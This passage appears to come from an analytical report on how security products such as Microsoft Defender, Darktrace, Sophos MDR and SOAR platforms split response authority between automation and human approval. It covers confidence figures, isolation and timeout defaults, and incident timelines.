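In a second case, at a Swedish construction company in March 2024, Defender did act. The phishing email arrived at 9:21 a.m., the first suspicious sign-in came at 9:42, and the account was disabled in Microsoft's cloud directory at 10:15, after the change synchronized from the company's own servers. That was faster than the logistics company's five hours, but the attacker may still have had 33 minutes, longer than CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes, even though no person had to approve anything.

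Partyka's slides confirm that attack disruption was on by default from early on. Microsoft also extended it to organizations that had only the endpoint product. These organizations get less protection, because detections that depend on email or cloud data don't work without the products that collect that data.

### What 99% confidence means

Before broad release, Microsoft tests new detectors (the models and rules that decide when to contain something) in audit mode, a form of shadow mode. It then gradually releases those that meet its quality requirements to customers, and its staff continue to review the detectors' actions.

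Microsoft states a confidence of 99% or higher for containment actions, based on production data. It defines confidence as the precision of the detectors, measured by a signal-to-noise ratio. At that level, up to 100 of every 10,000 containments by Defender would affect a user or machine that was not under attack.

The example assumes that each detection leads to one containment. Microsoft counts detector hits, and a single hit can lead Defender to contain several accounts and computers. If wrong hits lead to more containments on average than correct ones, more than 1% of the affected people are innocent, even though the detectors' precision is still 99%.

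In a post promoting Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft also wrote that attack disruption does not act until it has reached "above 99.99% confidence" that an attack is under way. The same post reports that Microsoft disabled or contained 120,000 compromised accounts in six months. At that volume, 99% precision would mean about 1,200 wrong containments and 99.99% would mean about 12. The 99.99% figure may describe a model's confidence before it acts rather than how often it turns out to be right. The 99% figure is better for planning because Microsoft defines it and ties it to observed results.

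Precision also leaves out missed attacks. For the same 10,000 containments, Defender's precision would be identical whether it failed to contain 500 attacks or 50,000. A vendor can raise precision by acting less often. One customer, mtcsb, asked on Microsoft's forum how to turn off all automated actions on accounts. Another user replied that, in their experience, attack disruption had seldom triggered and had been fully justified each time. One person's experience proves little, but it is what a customer would expect to see from a cautious detector.

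The average error rate may not hold for a particular customer. Suppose the 10,000 containments fall on 1,000 organizations, ten each. The 100 mistakes could be spread over 100 organizations, or ten organizations could have nothing but mistakes. Some clustering is likely because the same cause can produce repeated mistakes at one company. For example, if administrators run remote commands on hundreds of machines every Sunday night, their work may look like an attack each time. Such a company can't easily measure its own error rate, since a dozen containments a year are far too few to estimate a rate of 1%.

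Even so, 99% is a strong argument for acting without approval. In the inequality that weighs delay against mistakes, a *p* of 0.99 favors immediate action unless a mistake would do more than 99 times the harm of waiting. If waiting does 20 units of harm, *C* would have to exceed 1,980 to justify waiting. The laptop in the earlier example, at 1 unit, and the database server, at 100, are both far below that. If precision for one company's administrators is really 90%, the limit drops to 180, which is still above both.

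Defender takes a milder action on systems that an organization cannot do without for even a few minutes. On domain controllers, the servers that manage logins, it blocks particular ports and directions of traffic but leaves essential functions running, according to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026). Microsoft also argues that detections on critical systems are more likely to be genuine because fewer harmless events occur there. That may be true of most servers, but the harmless events that do occur often come from administrators, whose commands attackers imitate.

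### Automatic isolation

In May 2026 Microsoft released a preview of a stronger action, in which attack disruption isolates a computer that an attacker is using as a foothold. Containment relies on neighboring machines to do the blocking, so it doesn't work for a laptop in a café, where there are no protected neighbors. Isolation works there because the Defender software on the laptop itself does the blocking.

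Microsoft limited the new isolation action to employees' workstations that run Defender and are involved in the incident. Isolation ends automatically after a set period, and an operator can release the machine sooner. Organizations can also define programs and network destinations that stay reachable during isolation.

The evidence for 99% precision comes from the detectors, so it can carry over when Microsoft attaches a new action to the same verdict. Evidence about *C* does not carry over in the same way, because losing network access on a laptop harms an employee more than losing access to some file servers. The restriction to workstations and the time limit are sensible because they limit the harm of a mistake before anyone has measured that harm.

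Because the isolation has a time limit, the laptop eventually reconnects even if the SOC has never looked at the incident and the intruder's program is still on the machine. Microsoft warns operators that releasing a machine too early could let an attacker resume. The announcement does not give the length of the isolation period, which matters a great deal to a company with no staff on duty over the weekend.

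Microsoft published one case in detail, from QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC. An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code from the attacker. Two detectors raised alerts at 9:23:20. Defender took 102 seconds to correlate the alerts and select a response, which was to isolate the computer. It started the isolation 14 seconds later and finished at 9:25:28, 128 seconds after the alerts.

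Microsoft credits the isolation with stopping the attack before its second stage could establish itself or spread. But the malicious file had run at some point between 8:30 and 9:22, before the timing began, and the second stage was already executing at 9:23:20. Isolation probably did prevent further harm, since investigators saw no more malicious activity afterwards. However, one success that Microsoft selected can't show how often isolation works or how often it isolates the wrong machine.

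Isolation can also be hard to carry out or reverse. According to trackr.live, Defender keeps trying to isolate an offline laptop for up to three days, so a decision made on Friday may disconnect an employee on Monday. A computer that sends all of its traffic through a company VPN (an encrypted link to the office network) may lose contact with Defender's cloud service once isolated, in which case an operator's release command would presumably not reach it. A team should test releasing a spare laptop of each common type before relying on the ability to reverse isolation.

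By late November 2026, Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender XDR Updates & Release Notes* (2026) had listed no general release of automatic isolation, though the list is incomplete.

Microsoft has also begun to act on accounts before an attacker uses them. Its predictive shielding feature, in preview since November 2025, estimates where an intruder will go next. The feature's ability to contain users became generally available in March 2026 and applies to people whose passwords the intruder could probably obtain. The 99% figure is hard to apply here because, if Defender contains an account and no attacker ever touches it, the log doesn't show whether the action was a success or a mistake.

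### The approval settings that survive

In September 2026 Microsoft removed automated investigation as a separate feature of the endpoint product. Microsoft's *MC1411577* (2026) announced that analysts could no longer start an investigation by hand and that customers' scripts for doing so would stop working. Detection and response would run as part of the always-on antivirus protection, and analysts could examine a machine by running a full antivirus scan. Everywan objected that a scan looks for bad files on one disk and does not trace how far a threat has spread, as an investigation did.

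The notice does not mention the automation levels. Everywan found all five levels and the seven-day timeout still in Microsoft's documentation on August 31, the day before the change, and observed that the notice does not withdraw the Action center, pending actions or undo. The approval settings for files therefore remain documented. It is uncertain how many actions still wait for approval under them, because the settings governed investigations that no longer run separately, and Microsoft now describes response on endpoints as automatic.

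Some email actions still need approval, because Microsoft left automated investigation in Defender for Office 365 unchanged. The software groups similar malicious messages into clusters, and administrators choose which types of cluster it may remove automatically. According to Microsoft, the other types wait for approval, and so does any cluster of more than 10,000 messages. Like the ten-device rule, this limit requires a person to approve an action when a single mistake would affect many users.

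Attack disruption has no approval mode, and the names of the automation levels can mislead administrators about this. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* describes the strictest "Semi" level as requiring approval for all remediation actions. But Microsoft's configuration instructions state that attack disruption can act on devices at the "Semi" level without manual approval. Only "no automated response" exempts a group of devices. If an administrator picks "Semi" to keep a person in charge, Defender needs approval to quarantine a file but may still contain the whole computer without it.

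If *C* were the only consideration, the inequality would suggest the reverse, because quarantining one file usually does less harm than cutting off a computer. Microsoft can defend the arrangement by arguing that the intrusions it disrupts do far more damage per minute than an ordinary malicious file, so *D* is larger too, and that it requires stronger evidence before it contains anything.

### A shadow test that the vendor runs

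A SOC normally runs a shadow test itself. With attack disruption, Microsoft runs the test, evaluates the results and decides whether to promote the detector, and customers receive that decision as an update.

Testing by the vendor has advantages. Most organizations will not see enough ransomware attacks in a decade to test a detector on them. Microsoft reports disrupting 35,000 such incidents a month, so it can test rare patterns on far more data than any one SOC could collect. It can also withdraw or correct a faulty detector for all customers at once. A company with two analysts would never get around to running its own test, so it is much better off with a good one from the vendor.

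However, customers have to take the results largely on trust. Microsoft has not published how long detectors stay in audit mode, how many fail, or how many detections the 99% figure is based on. trackr.live notes that it has also released no false-positive rates for the deployed system. Microsoft also assesses the accuracy of its own detections. It classifies incidents with help from experts, but also with machine-learning outputs and correlation across products, which are the same kinds of evidence the detectors use. If the detectors and the classification process both mistake a company's unusual backup tool for an intruder, Microsoft may record the wrong containment as correct.

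The detectors also keep changing. Microsoft treats continuous evaluation and retraining as a safeguard, and it probably is one, but it also means that a customer's past good experience was with a somewhat different system. Prinos and Brush (2026) describe the same shift across leading endpoint products, from rules that operators configured to autonomous components whose decisions operators cannot inspect.

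Defender records every disruption action in a table that analysts can search, so a customer's SOC can list its own containments each quarter and count the ones it had to reverse. The SOC finds wrong actions this way only after they have affected someone.

Opting out of attack disruption would come closer to a local shadow test. Customers who opt out still receive the related alerts, but Defender takes no automatic action, so a team could compare the alerts with its analysts' conclusions for a few months. Because analysts would see the alerts as they worked, this would be closer to recommend-only mode than to a true shadow test. The organization would also lose the protection during the trial. Microsoft requires a support request with an explanation before it will switch the feature off, so the process seems designed for customers who want to stop using the feature rather than test it.

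### Why Microsoft advises against exclusions

Customers can exclude particular users, device groups and IP addresses from automatic containment without opting out entirely. Microsoft advises against this because exclusions make attack disruption less effective. Attack disruption is meant to contain every asset the intruder controls. If Defender contains four compromised accounts but a fifth is excluded, the intruder can keep using the fifth. The accounts that organizations most want to exclude, such as those of administrators and executives, are also among the most useful to steal.

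Excluding devices has a side effect too. To exempt a group of computers, an administrator sets it to "no automated response", which also turns off the automated removal of malicious files that investigations used to provide. A hospital that only wants to keep its operating-room computers online would give up more protection than it intended.

But Microsoft bases its advice on what it can measure. It can estimate *p* from data on thousands of organizations, but it doesn't know *C* for a particular machine, such as the tablet a surgeon is using or the workstation that releases a bank's payments. For the same reason, Johns Hopkins left the final check to the receiving organization, and trackr.live recommends that business managers, not the SOC alone, decide which machines Defender may never isolate.

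In *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, Enriquez (2026) warned that attackers could provoke automatic containment to lock an organization out of its own systems. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, but told CSO Online for *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) that customers should keep attack disruption on and exclude selected assets where their operations require it. This advice is more permissive than the documentation, which discourages exclusions in general.

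For many machines, partial isolation is an option. If an organization has listed programs or destinations that must stay reachable, automatic isolation keeps them reachable. The bank could keep its payment workstation connected to the payment system and let Defender cut off everything else. An intruder on that workstation could still reach the payment system, so the list needs care. If even partial isolation is unacceptable, the organization can exclude the machine, but then someone has to be on call to answer its alerts at night.

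## Darktrace's human confirmation mode and an attack before office hours

Unlike Microsoft's attack disruption, Darktrace's response software has an approval mode, which the company calls *human confirmation mode*. The software learns how each user and device on a network normally behaves and reacts when one of them does something unusual. In active mode it acts without approval, while in human confirmation mode it proposes an action and waits for someone to approve it. Darktrace's product brief describes human confirmation mode as a way for customers to build trust in the software. In August 2022, one customer was still using this mode when malware reached a server before the working day began.

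### From blocking one connection to quarantine

Most of the software's actions are milder than taking a computer off the network. Darktrace lists several, which run roughly from mild to severe:

1. Block one kind of connection, such as outgoing file transfers on a particular port.
2. Hold the device to its "pattern of life", so that it can do only what it or similar devices normally do.
3. Block all of the device's outgoing or incoming traffic.
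4. Quarantine the device.

Blocks can have a time limit. In PeerSpot's *Darktrace* (2026), a collection of user reviews, an administrator at the company Tharisa says that when more than 2.5 gigabytes of data leave the network within a few minutes, the software blocks the transfer for an hour and alerts the team. If the transfer continues, the software extends the block, up to full isolation.

A mild action lowers *C*, the harm done by a mistake. For example, an accountant whose laptop is restricted to its usual behavior can still open the payroll system. But this restriction most affects people doing something legitimate for the first time. Another PeerSpot reviewer got an alert when a developer copied files to a cloud service for the first time. The copying was ordinary work, and an automatic block would have interrupted it.

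In an older attack, the software's proposals escalated while nobody answered them. Max Heinemeyer of Darktrace, who called confirmation a "starter mode", described the attack in *Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response* (2019). When a computer downloaded a suspicious program, the software proposed blocking a single address and port. After the computer contacted the same server again, the software proposed blocking all of its outgoing traffic. Days later, as the malware spread to 28 other machines, the software made two more proposals, at 08:03 and 08:43. The security team did not respond in time, and 40 devices began encrypting files. The attack lasted five days, so an empty office at night can't explain all of the delay.

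### Authority by hour, device and event

Darktrace lets customers limit autonomous action to certain times, devices or events. A team could let the software act alone from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. and require human confirmation during the day. It could also let the software restrict laptops at any hour but require confirmation for servers, or let it stop mass file encryption immediately but require confirmation before it acts on unusual uploads.

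The case for a night schedule follows from the inequality that weighs delay against mistakes. Requests wait longer at night, so *D*, the damage done during the wait, is larger. Fewer people are using the machines, so *C*, the harm from a mistaken block, is usually smaller. As an invented example, suppose an attacker does one unit of harm every five minutes, and analysts answer in ten minutes by day and three hours at night. *D* is then 2 by day and 36 at night. If *C* is 6 by day and 2 at night, acting without approval makes sense when the chance of a real attack is above 75% by day, but above only about 5% at night. An alert between those thresholds would wait for approval by day and trigger an immediate block at night.

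However, some machines do their most important work at night. In *Why AAA Washington Chose Autonomous Response* (2022), Ron Nichols, a security analyst at the roadside assistance and insurance organization, describes what Darktrace reported in its first week there: a backup appliance was sending a gigabyte to an East Coast data center every other night. Nichols does not describe this as an attack. If it was a real backup, a night-time rule against large uploads could have stopped it with nobody around to notice.

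Other vendors offer similar limits. WithSecure's *Changes in EDR Automated Responses* describes a schedule that restricts automatic device isolation to chosen times, such as outside office hours. AgileBlue's *Leverage The Power of Autonomous Response* explains how administrators tag each device for manual response, isolation only or full response. Devices stay on manual response until an administrator enrolls them, so any device they overlook gets no automatic protection.

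Limiting autonomous response by device also leaves gaps that an intruder can use. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Evzona, 2026) describes an early 2026 case in which a Darktrace customer had turned on autonomous response but had not fully configured it on the affected devices. An intruder with stolen remote-access credentials scanned the network on the first day, sent more than 200 megabytes to cloud storage on the third, and encrypted thousands of files on the fourth. Evzona, a Darktrace analyst, concluded that the customer had responded too slowly, since the software had detected suspicious activity from the start. It is unclear whether the customer had left those devices in confirmation mode, excluded them on purpose or not finished the setup, but in each case someone would have had to act on the alerts by hand.

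### The server infected on a Monday morning

The August 2022 incident involved XorDDoS, malware that takes over machines, mostly running Linux, and uses them to flood other systems with traffic. The detection log published in Darktrace (2022) makes it possible to calculate the approval delay. The customer, in the Asia-Pacific region, connected a new server to the internet on August 10. Thousands of login attempts failed over the next five days. At midnight on August 15, a login from an address associated with scanning succeeded, probably because someone had guessed the password.

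| Local time, August 15 | Event | Minutes from the proposed block |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | An outsider logs in, stays about an hour and a half, and uploads 3.3 megabytes | −396 |
| 06:07 | The software flags a compressed file that the server downloaded from an unfamiliar site | −29 |
| 06:36 | The software proposes blocking all outgoing connections for an hour | 0 |
| 06:59 | The server downloads two malicious programs disguised as text files | 23 |
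| 07:04 | The software flags repeated attempts to contact the attacker's servers | 28 |
| 08:54 | The customer quarantines the server by hand | 138 |

Someone therefore had 23 minutes to approve the block before the malicious programs arrived. An on-call analyst with the phone app could have approved it, but Darktrace thinks probably nobody was available. The server stayed connected for 138 minutes after the proposal and had the malware on it for the last 115.

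The wait seems to have done little damage. According to Darktrace, the customer's firewall apparently blocked the malware's attempts to contact its controllers, and Darktrace describes no attack launched from the server. The customer was lucky to have a second defense, because malware that encrypts files could have done far more harm in two hours.

A team could also reasonably have hesitated over this proposal. The server was five days old, so the software had had little time to learn the server's normal behavior, and new servers often download software from unfamiliar sites. The midnight login was stronger evidence of an attack, but the first proposed block in the published log came more than six hours later.

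### Testing the claim that active mode would have prevented the attack

Darktrace wrote that the attack would have been "entirely prevented" if the software had not been in confirmation mode. The claim is plausible for the download, because a block on outgoing connections from 06:36 to 07:36 would have been in force at 06:59, when the server fetched the two programs.

But blocking outgoing connections at 06:36 could not undo the intruder's midnight login to the server or remove the 3.3 megabytes of uploaded data. It also might not have stopped the intruder from logging in again from outside and uploading the malware directly.

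The block would also have lapsed at 07:36, 78 minutes before the customer acted. Darktrace argued that the extra hour would have given the security team time to get back online, but the customer took longer than that to act. If the intruder had retried the download at 07:40, only a renewed or new block would have stopped it.

The software can extend a block, as the Tharisa administrator described, but it needs evidence to act on. In the log, the strongest signs of infection came from the 06:59 download and the malware's traffic afterwards. A successful block would have prevented both, so the software might have detected no further suspicious activity and let the block expire. Darktrace's analysts also alerted the customer after the malware started trying to contact its controllers. Without that traffic, the customer might have arrived at work with no urgent warning and a server that the intruder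 could still enter.

It is also uncertain whether the block would have worked, because nobody carried it out. A security analyst at a healthcare company told PeerSpot that Darktrace stops traffic by sending forged messages that tell the two ends to close their connection. In the analyst's experience, this fails in a shared data center where the customer does not control the underlying network.

Active mode would probably have delayed the infection by at least half an hour, and it might have prevented it if the intruder's script tried the download only once. Preventing the whole attack would have required further action by the software or a person.

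In a more recent case, attackers from the extortion group World Leaks targeted a healthcare organization where Darktrace's autonomous response was active. Kelly (2026) reports in *When Reality Diverges from the Playbook* that the software initially blocked suspicious connections, but the attack continued once the blocks expired. Although the software kept taking action as the attack progressed, the attackers sent more than 80 gigabytes to a storage service in late December and encrypted files in January 2026.

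The World Leaks attackers were harder to counter than an automated XorDDoS infection because they had probably been in the network for three months and were using administrator credentials and ordinary management tools. Kelly, who works for Darktrace, acknowledged that attackers can regain the advantage if the security team doesn't act before the block ends. Microsoft's time-limited isolation has the same weakness.

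### Which incidents a vendor publishes

Darktrace chooses which incidents to write about, and its *Autonomous Response, Everywhere* (2022) includes one attack in each mode. At a technology firm using confirmation mode, an intruder took over an employee's account at the weekend and sent more than 200 phishing emails. At another organization, which was using active mode, ransomware started on a Friday night after the security team had left, and the software stopped the attack before it encrypted any files.

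These stories show that off-hours delays happen and that automatic action can sometimes stop an attack, but not how often, because Darktrace does not report how many weekend attacks its customers stopped by clicking to confirm a response, or how many the software failed to stop in active mode. Kelly's account is a useful exception because it describes an attack that succeeded despite autonomous action.

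The case study doesn't mention wrongful blocks. An employee losing access to a supplier's website for an hour is unlikely to be the subject of a case study, but a customer choosing a mode needs to know how often that happens. BTW Media's *Darktrace is only as strong as the anomaly decision* similarly criticizes Darktrace's customer stories for leaving out reversed decisions and the original rate of false alarms. It recommends that buyers run a trial on their own network and count the business interruptions the software causes.

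### How customers left confirmation mode

Darktrace says that many organizations start in confirmation mode and switch to fully autonomous mode within weeks. In *What is Autonomous Response and how does it work across the enterprise?* (2022), Heinemeyer attributed the switch to the software's growing accuracy as it learns its surroundings. Neither says how many customers switched or how many later went back. Darktrace also reports that 85% of its customers use detection and autonomous response together, but it does not break that figure down by mode.

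A team might also leave confirmation mode because it can't keep up with the requests, whether or not the proposals have been accurate. Dan Fein, a Darktrace vice president, wrote in Dark Reading's *4 Ways to Handle AI Decision-Making in Cybersecurity* (2023) that having a person decide on every action often takes far more staff than an organization can realistically provide.

AAA Washington chose Darktrace because it had nobody to respond to an attack at 3 a.m. Nichols wrote that the organization was risk-averse and started in confirmation mode to assess the accuracy and severity of the proposed actions. The software took about two weeks to learn the network, and the team soon found its actions "extremely accurate, and minimally disruptive." The software never quarantined a device. Nichols does not say when the organization left confirmation mode, but later mentions getting phone notifications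 of autonomous actions.

The team was looking at the right things, but the account omits how many proposals the software made, how many the team rejected and whether any attacks went undetected. A short trial may produce few proposals, because the software is meant to act only on serious threats. If one proposal in ten were wrong, a team that saw ten would still have about a one in three chance of seeing no mistakes.

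Bruckstein (2026), in *Resilience at the Speed of AI*, describes a longer wait at an institution that had recently suffered a ransomware attack. Bruckstein, who was in charge of security there, let the software learn normal behavior for 90 days before making it fully autonomous. In one 30-day period it ran more than 2,500 investigations and resolved 92% of the false positives, leaving fewer than 200 cases for staff. These figures show how much triage work the software saved, but not how many connections it blocked or how many of those blocks were mistakes. They also appear to come from after the switch to full autonomy, in which case they could not have justified it.

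Both organizations define the learning period by its length, but one gives two weeks and the other 90 days. PeerSpot's reviewers report anything from one week to six months. A university network may need longer than an office because students and researchers keep doing new things. But the software can finish learning what is normal before anyone has checked whether its proposals are right.

One customer switched to autonomous mode in the middle of an attack. *Stopping Trickbot* (Jarvis, 2022) describes how malware spread from one server to about 280 devices at a public administration organization in 2021. More than a month later, some of those devices downloaded what was probably ransomware. The organization asked Darktrace for help and turned on autonomous action, which blocked the scanning and outgoing connections before the ransomware ran. The organization planned to stay in autonomous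 mode. In the inequality, *D* had become so large that almost any mistaken block was worth risking, which justified the switch during the attack. But the episode was weak evidence about how often the software would interrupt ordinary work when the organization was not under attack.

None of these accounts reports how long people took to answer the software's requests. A team can measure this in confirmation mode but not in a shadow test. A team that found a typical wait of five minutes by day and three hours at night could let the software act alone at night and still require human confirmation during office hours. It could also count how many unanswered requests concerned real attacks, as the one at 06:36 did.

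## Sophos's managed service and what happens when nobody answers

When malware reached a Darktrace customer's server at 6:59 on a Monday morning, the software had already proposed a block, but probably nobody was available to approve it. Many organizations avoid this problem by paying an outside company to watch their networks around the clock, a service called managed detection and response (MDR). The British security company Sophos sells one of the largest, with 40,000 customers in May 2026, according to Sophos (2026). Because the analysts are defending someone else's network, the customer has to decide in advance what they may do without asking, and what they should do if they ask and nobody answers.

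### Three modes and a checkbox

Each customer chooses one of three response modes during setup. Sophos' *Managed Detection and Response and Managed Detection and Response Plus*, the contract terms that the company revised on October 9, 2026, defines them. Under *Authorize*, Sophos acts against a threat and then informs the customer. Under *Collaborate*, it investigates but needs the customer's written consent to respond, although it may query machines and collect evidence without that consent. Under *Notify Only*, it gives advice and the customer carries out the response. Authorize is therefore a very broad pre-approved action set, Collaborate is approval mode and Notify Only is recommend-only mode. Customers can change the mode at any time, so they can take authority back without negotiating.

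Sophos' *MDR threat response* uses a ransomware attack to illustrate the difference between Authorize and Collaborate. Under Authorize, the analysts stop the attack and then contact the customer. Under Collaborate, they contact the customer first. The example assumes that the contact answers. Someone on holiday without a laptop, or at home with a sick child, can then give permission and leave the work to Sophos.

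Under Collaborate, the customer can tick a checkbox to have Sophos switch to Authorize once it has tried all of the customer's contacts and none has acknowledged. This option is called "Collaborate then Authorize" in the contract. If the box is not ticked, the analysts have to keep waiting for consent while the ransomware runs.

Sophos' *MDR settings*, the instructions for larger organizations, first says that under Collaborate Sophos will act if it can't reach the contacts, but then describes this as a checkbox. The fallback is optional in the contract, so a customer who wants it should make sure the box is ticked.

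### How the contact list runs out

According to Sophos's *MDR setup*, a customer can name a primary, a secondary and a tertiary contact, and during an active threat Sophos tries each in turn until someone responds. If nobody responds, Sophos may act once it has tried everyone on the list, however long that takes. The contract requires "reasonable attempts" but doesn't specify how many calls Sophos must make or how long it must wait for a contact to call back.

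The length of the list therefore affects how soon Sophos can act. The setup page accepts a single contact, although the contract calls for at least two. If the only contact sleeps through the call, Sophos may exhaust the list within minutes. Adding two more people makes an answer more likely, but also lengthens the wait before Sophos may act without one.

The contract contains time limits, but none triggers the fallback. In high and critical cases, the customer agrees to make commercially reasonable efforts to acknowledge Sophos within 60 minutes. Sophos aims to open a case within two minutes of receiving a detection and to begin an initial action, which may be only a phone call, within another 30. If Sophos took the full 32 minutes to call and the customer took the full hour to respond, the acknowledgment would come 92 minutes after the detection. Sophos would presumably call much sooner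 about active ransomware, but the customer's 60 minutes alone are about twice CrowdStrike's average breakout time.

A missing acknowledgment, rather than missing permission, triggers the fallback. Suppose an IT assistant answers at 3:10 a.m. and says the manager has to decide, but the manager never calls back. Because someone has acknowledged Sophos, the fallback does not apply on the contract's wording, and Sophos still has no written consent. The company would have been better protected if the assistant had not answered. To prevent this, the contract requires contacts who have the authority to approve responses, but the customer has to keep that list accurate as people change jobs.

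How Sophos contacts a customer depends on the severity of the case. It phones about critical cases, and about high-severity cases if it has not contained the threat or needs permission. For medium-severity cases, it sends an email or updates the case record. The documentation ties the fallback to phone attempts, so an unanswered medium-severity case may never trigger it. Sophos's examples of medium severity include administrative activity with no clear malicious context, and an intruder using a stolen administrator password may look like that at first. If more evidence arrives, Sophos can raise the severity and start calling.

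### One mode for many actions

Organizations with several divisions can set a different mode for each one, but within a division the mode covers almost everything Sophos does in response. Sophos's list of supported actions includes isolating computers, deleting files, blocking addresses, disabling accounts and resetting passwords. Customers who choose Authorize approve all of them in advance, but under Collaborate Sophos needs their consent even for the mild ones.

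Guardz, another security company, lets customers set each action to "Approved" or "Approval Required". In the settings it documents, analysts can isolate a computer or end a user's sessions without approval but need it to suspend an account. This is closer to granting authority by action class, although the same setting still applies to a receptionist's account and the finance director's.

Sophos customers can keep analysts from logging in to sensitive devices by putting those devices in a group and turning off Live Response, the analysts' remote access tool. The analysts may still be able to isolate the devices, because Sophos lists isolation separately from the actions it performs through remote access. A hospital that wants its operating-room computers to stay online should ask Sophos whether the setting also prevents isolation before relying on it. In an older version of its managed service,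 Rapid7 asked customers for a list of users and machines, such as critical servers, to exclude from quarantine.

In 2025 Sophos extended the modes to Microsoft 365, the email and office service that many of its customers use. As Murray, in *Sophos MDR*, explains, analysts gained three actions:

- They can block a user's sign-in, which locks out an intruder with a stolen password.
- They can end the user's current sessions, which removes an intruder who is already inside.
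- They can disable suspicious inbox rules, which intruders use to move or delete messages that would alert the victim.

The analysts take these actions immediately under Authorize, and under Collaborate they wait for consent or for the fallback. The harm from a mistake differs a lot among the three actions. An employee whose sessions are ended by mistake has to sign in again, while one whose sign-in is blocked has no email until someone restores the account. Murray notes that Sophos can restore it in seconds, but somebody first has to realize that the block was wrong. A cautious customer might want to authorize ending sessions but not blocking sign-in, and the choice of mode doesn't allow that.

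The contract also places most of the risk on the customer. By authorizing changes, the customer accepts that those changes could interrupt its systems. If the customer refuses a request and the attack gets worse, Sophos is not liable for the damage. Sophos is also not responsible for delays that occur because the customer's contacts were unavailable.

### Whether the modes bind AI agents

Sophos's setup pages describe the responders as people, the "MDR Operations team". At first, Sophos's AI agents did the work that comes before a response. In *Sophos AI Agents*, Hovor describes one agent that triages new detections and another that investigates cases and recommends actions. Human analysts then confirm the findings and act.

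By May 2026 Sophos was carrying out some responses without waiting for an analyst. It reported that AI had closed 52% of MDR cases over the previous year without human intervention. Where AI had authority to resolve a case, the fully automated response came 89 seconds after the case was opened. Analysts still made the high-stakes decisions.

The contract appears to bind these automated responses to the mode the customer chose. Sophos defines a response action as something it does "manually or through Sophos's automated systems", and the mode governs whether and how it takes response actions. An agent would therefore need written consent to isolate a laptop at a Collaborate customer, just as an analyst would. The contract does not mention AI agents by name, so this reading rests on its definitions. On the same reading, a customer who chose Authorize with Sophos's experienced analysts in mind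 has also authorized its software.

The 52% figure is a poor measure of how much authority the agents have, because a case can close without any response if the activity was harmless. If AI closed 5,200 of 10,000 cases, the figure would be 52% whether the agents had isolated a computer in 50 of those cases or in 3,000. Hovor's account suggests that much of the automated work involves routine, low-severity events. The term "response" is also ambiguous, since notifying the customer is a response action under the contract. If the 89-second figure is based on the same definition, some of those responses may have been messages.

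Fernando Montenegro of the research firm Futurum praised Sophos for publishing production data. But in *Does Sophos’ Agentic SOC Data Change the MDR Conversation?*, Montenegro (2026) asked how often Sophos's containment actions affected something harmless, and how openly it shares that rate with customers. Missed attacks matter just as much if most of the 52% were cases that AI closed as harmless. Under the contract, Sophos has no obligation to investigate activity it has already filtered out.

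Sophos says its analysts continuously calibrate the limits on its AI. The announcement gives no criteria for changing a limit, such as how many cases of one kind the agents had to judge correctly before they could close such cases alone.

### Products that treat silence as a refusal

Most approval systems do nothing if nobody answers. For example, pending actions in Microsoft Defender for Endpoint expire after seven days, as do pending email actions in Defender for Office 365.

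Splunk SOAR, an automation platform, can send an approval request to three groups of people before it expires. Administrators assign approvers to each system that the platform can control, such as a firewall. According to Splunk, a request goes first to the primary approvers. If too few of them approve in time and nobody refuses, it moves to the secondary approvers and the time limit restarts. The last group is the executive approvers. If they don't act either, the request expires and the action does not run.

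The time limits depend on severity. Splunk's *Configure the response times for service level agreements* gives defaults of 60 minutes for high severity, 720 for medium and 1,440 for low. With all three groups in place, a high-severity request could take three hours to expire and a low-severity one three days. An administrator can shorten these limits, and probably should for anything resembling ransomware, because by default the second group doesn't hear about a high-severity request until an hour has passed. Kaspersky's *Configuring manual approval of response actions* also sets a default of 60 minutes.

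Splunk does not run an action if the approvers fail to respond, but if a system has no approvers at all, every action on it runs immediately. An administrator who connects a new firewall and forgets to name an approver therefore gives the platform full authority over it.

Google's automation platform leaves more decisions to the person who writes the workflow, or playbook. A manual step pauses the playbook until someone executes or skips it, and Google Cloud's *Manage actions in playbooks* says that setting a deadline is optional. If the writer sets a deadline and nobody responds in time, the action fails. Google Cloud's *Assign actions and playbook blocks* explains that the writer chooses whether the playbook then stops or continues without that step.

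In version 6.10 of Palo Alto Networks' Cortex XSOAR platform, whoever writes a yes-or-no question can set it to complete automatically with either answer if nobody replies by the deadline, according to the company's *Playbook Task Fields* (2022). Palo Alto Networks' *Create a communication task*, for the related product Cortex XSIAM, includes an example that asks recipients the same question every hour for six hours. If nobody replies, the playbook proceeds as though someone had answered yes.

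The effect of that "yes" depends on the question. If the playbook asks "Should we isolate this laptop?", it isolates the laptop after six hours without an answer. If it asks "Was this you signing in from Lisbon?", the same default treats the sign-in as legitimate and may close the alert. Someone who copies the example without checking the wording could get the opposite of what the team wanted.

| Product and setting | Time allowed for an answer | If nobody answers |
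|---|---|---|
| Sophos, Collaborate | No limit | Sophos keeps waiting |
| Sophos, Collaborate then Authorize | Until Sophos has tried every contact | Sophos acts |
| Microsoft Defender for Office 365 | One week | The request expires |
| Splunk SOAR, high severity | 60 minutes for each group of approvers by default | The request moves up, then expires |
| Google Cloud | Set by the author, or no limit | The action fails if there is a deadline |
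| Palo Alto Networks Cortex XSOAR | Set by the author | The playbook follows the answer the author chose |

Vendors probably prefer inaction because customers are less likely to blame them for it. If software disconnects a server after an unanswered request, the customer complains to the vendor. If the request expires and the attack spreads, the customer is more likely to blame the attacker or the employee who missed the message.

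### Approval and veto

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, already distinguished between these arrangements in its list of ten ways to divide decisions between a person and a computer that controls an underwater robot. At the fifth level, the computer chooses an action and carries it out only if the person approves. At the sixth, it tells the person what it has chosen in time for them to stop it. At the seventh, it acts and tells the person afterwards. Later researchers called the fifth level management by consent and the sixth management by exception, and at the sixth they often gave the person a fixed time to veto the action.

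Sophos's Collaborate mode resembles the fifth level and its Authorize mode resembles the seventh, with human analysts in place of the computer. Collaborate then Authorize is close to the sixth, because a contact who answers can refuse the action, but it goes ahead if nobody answers.

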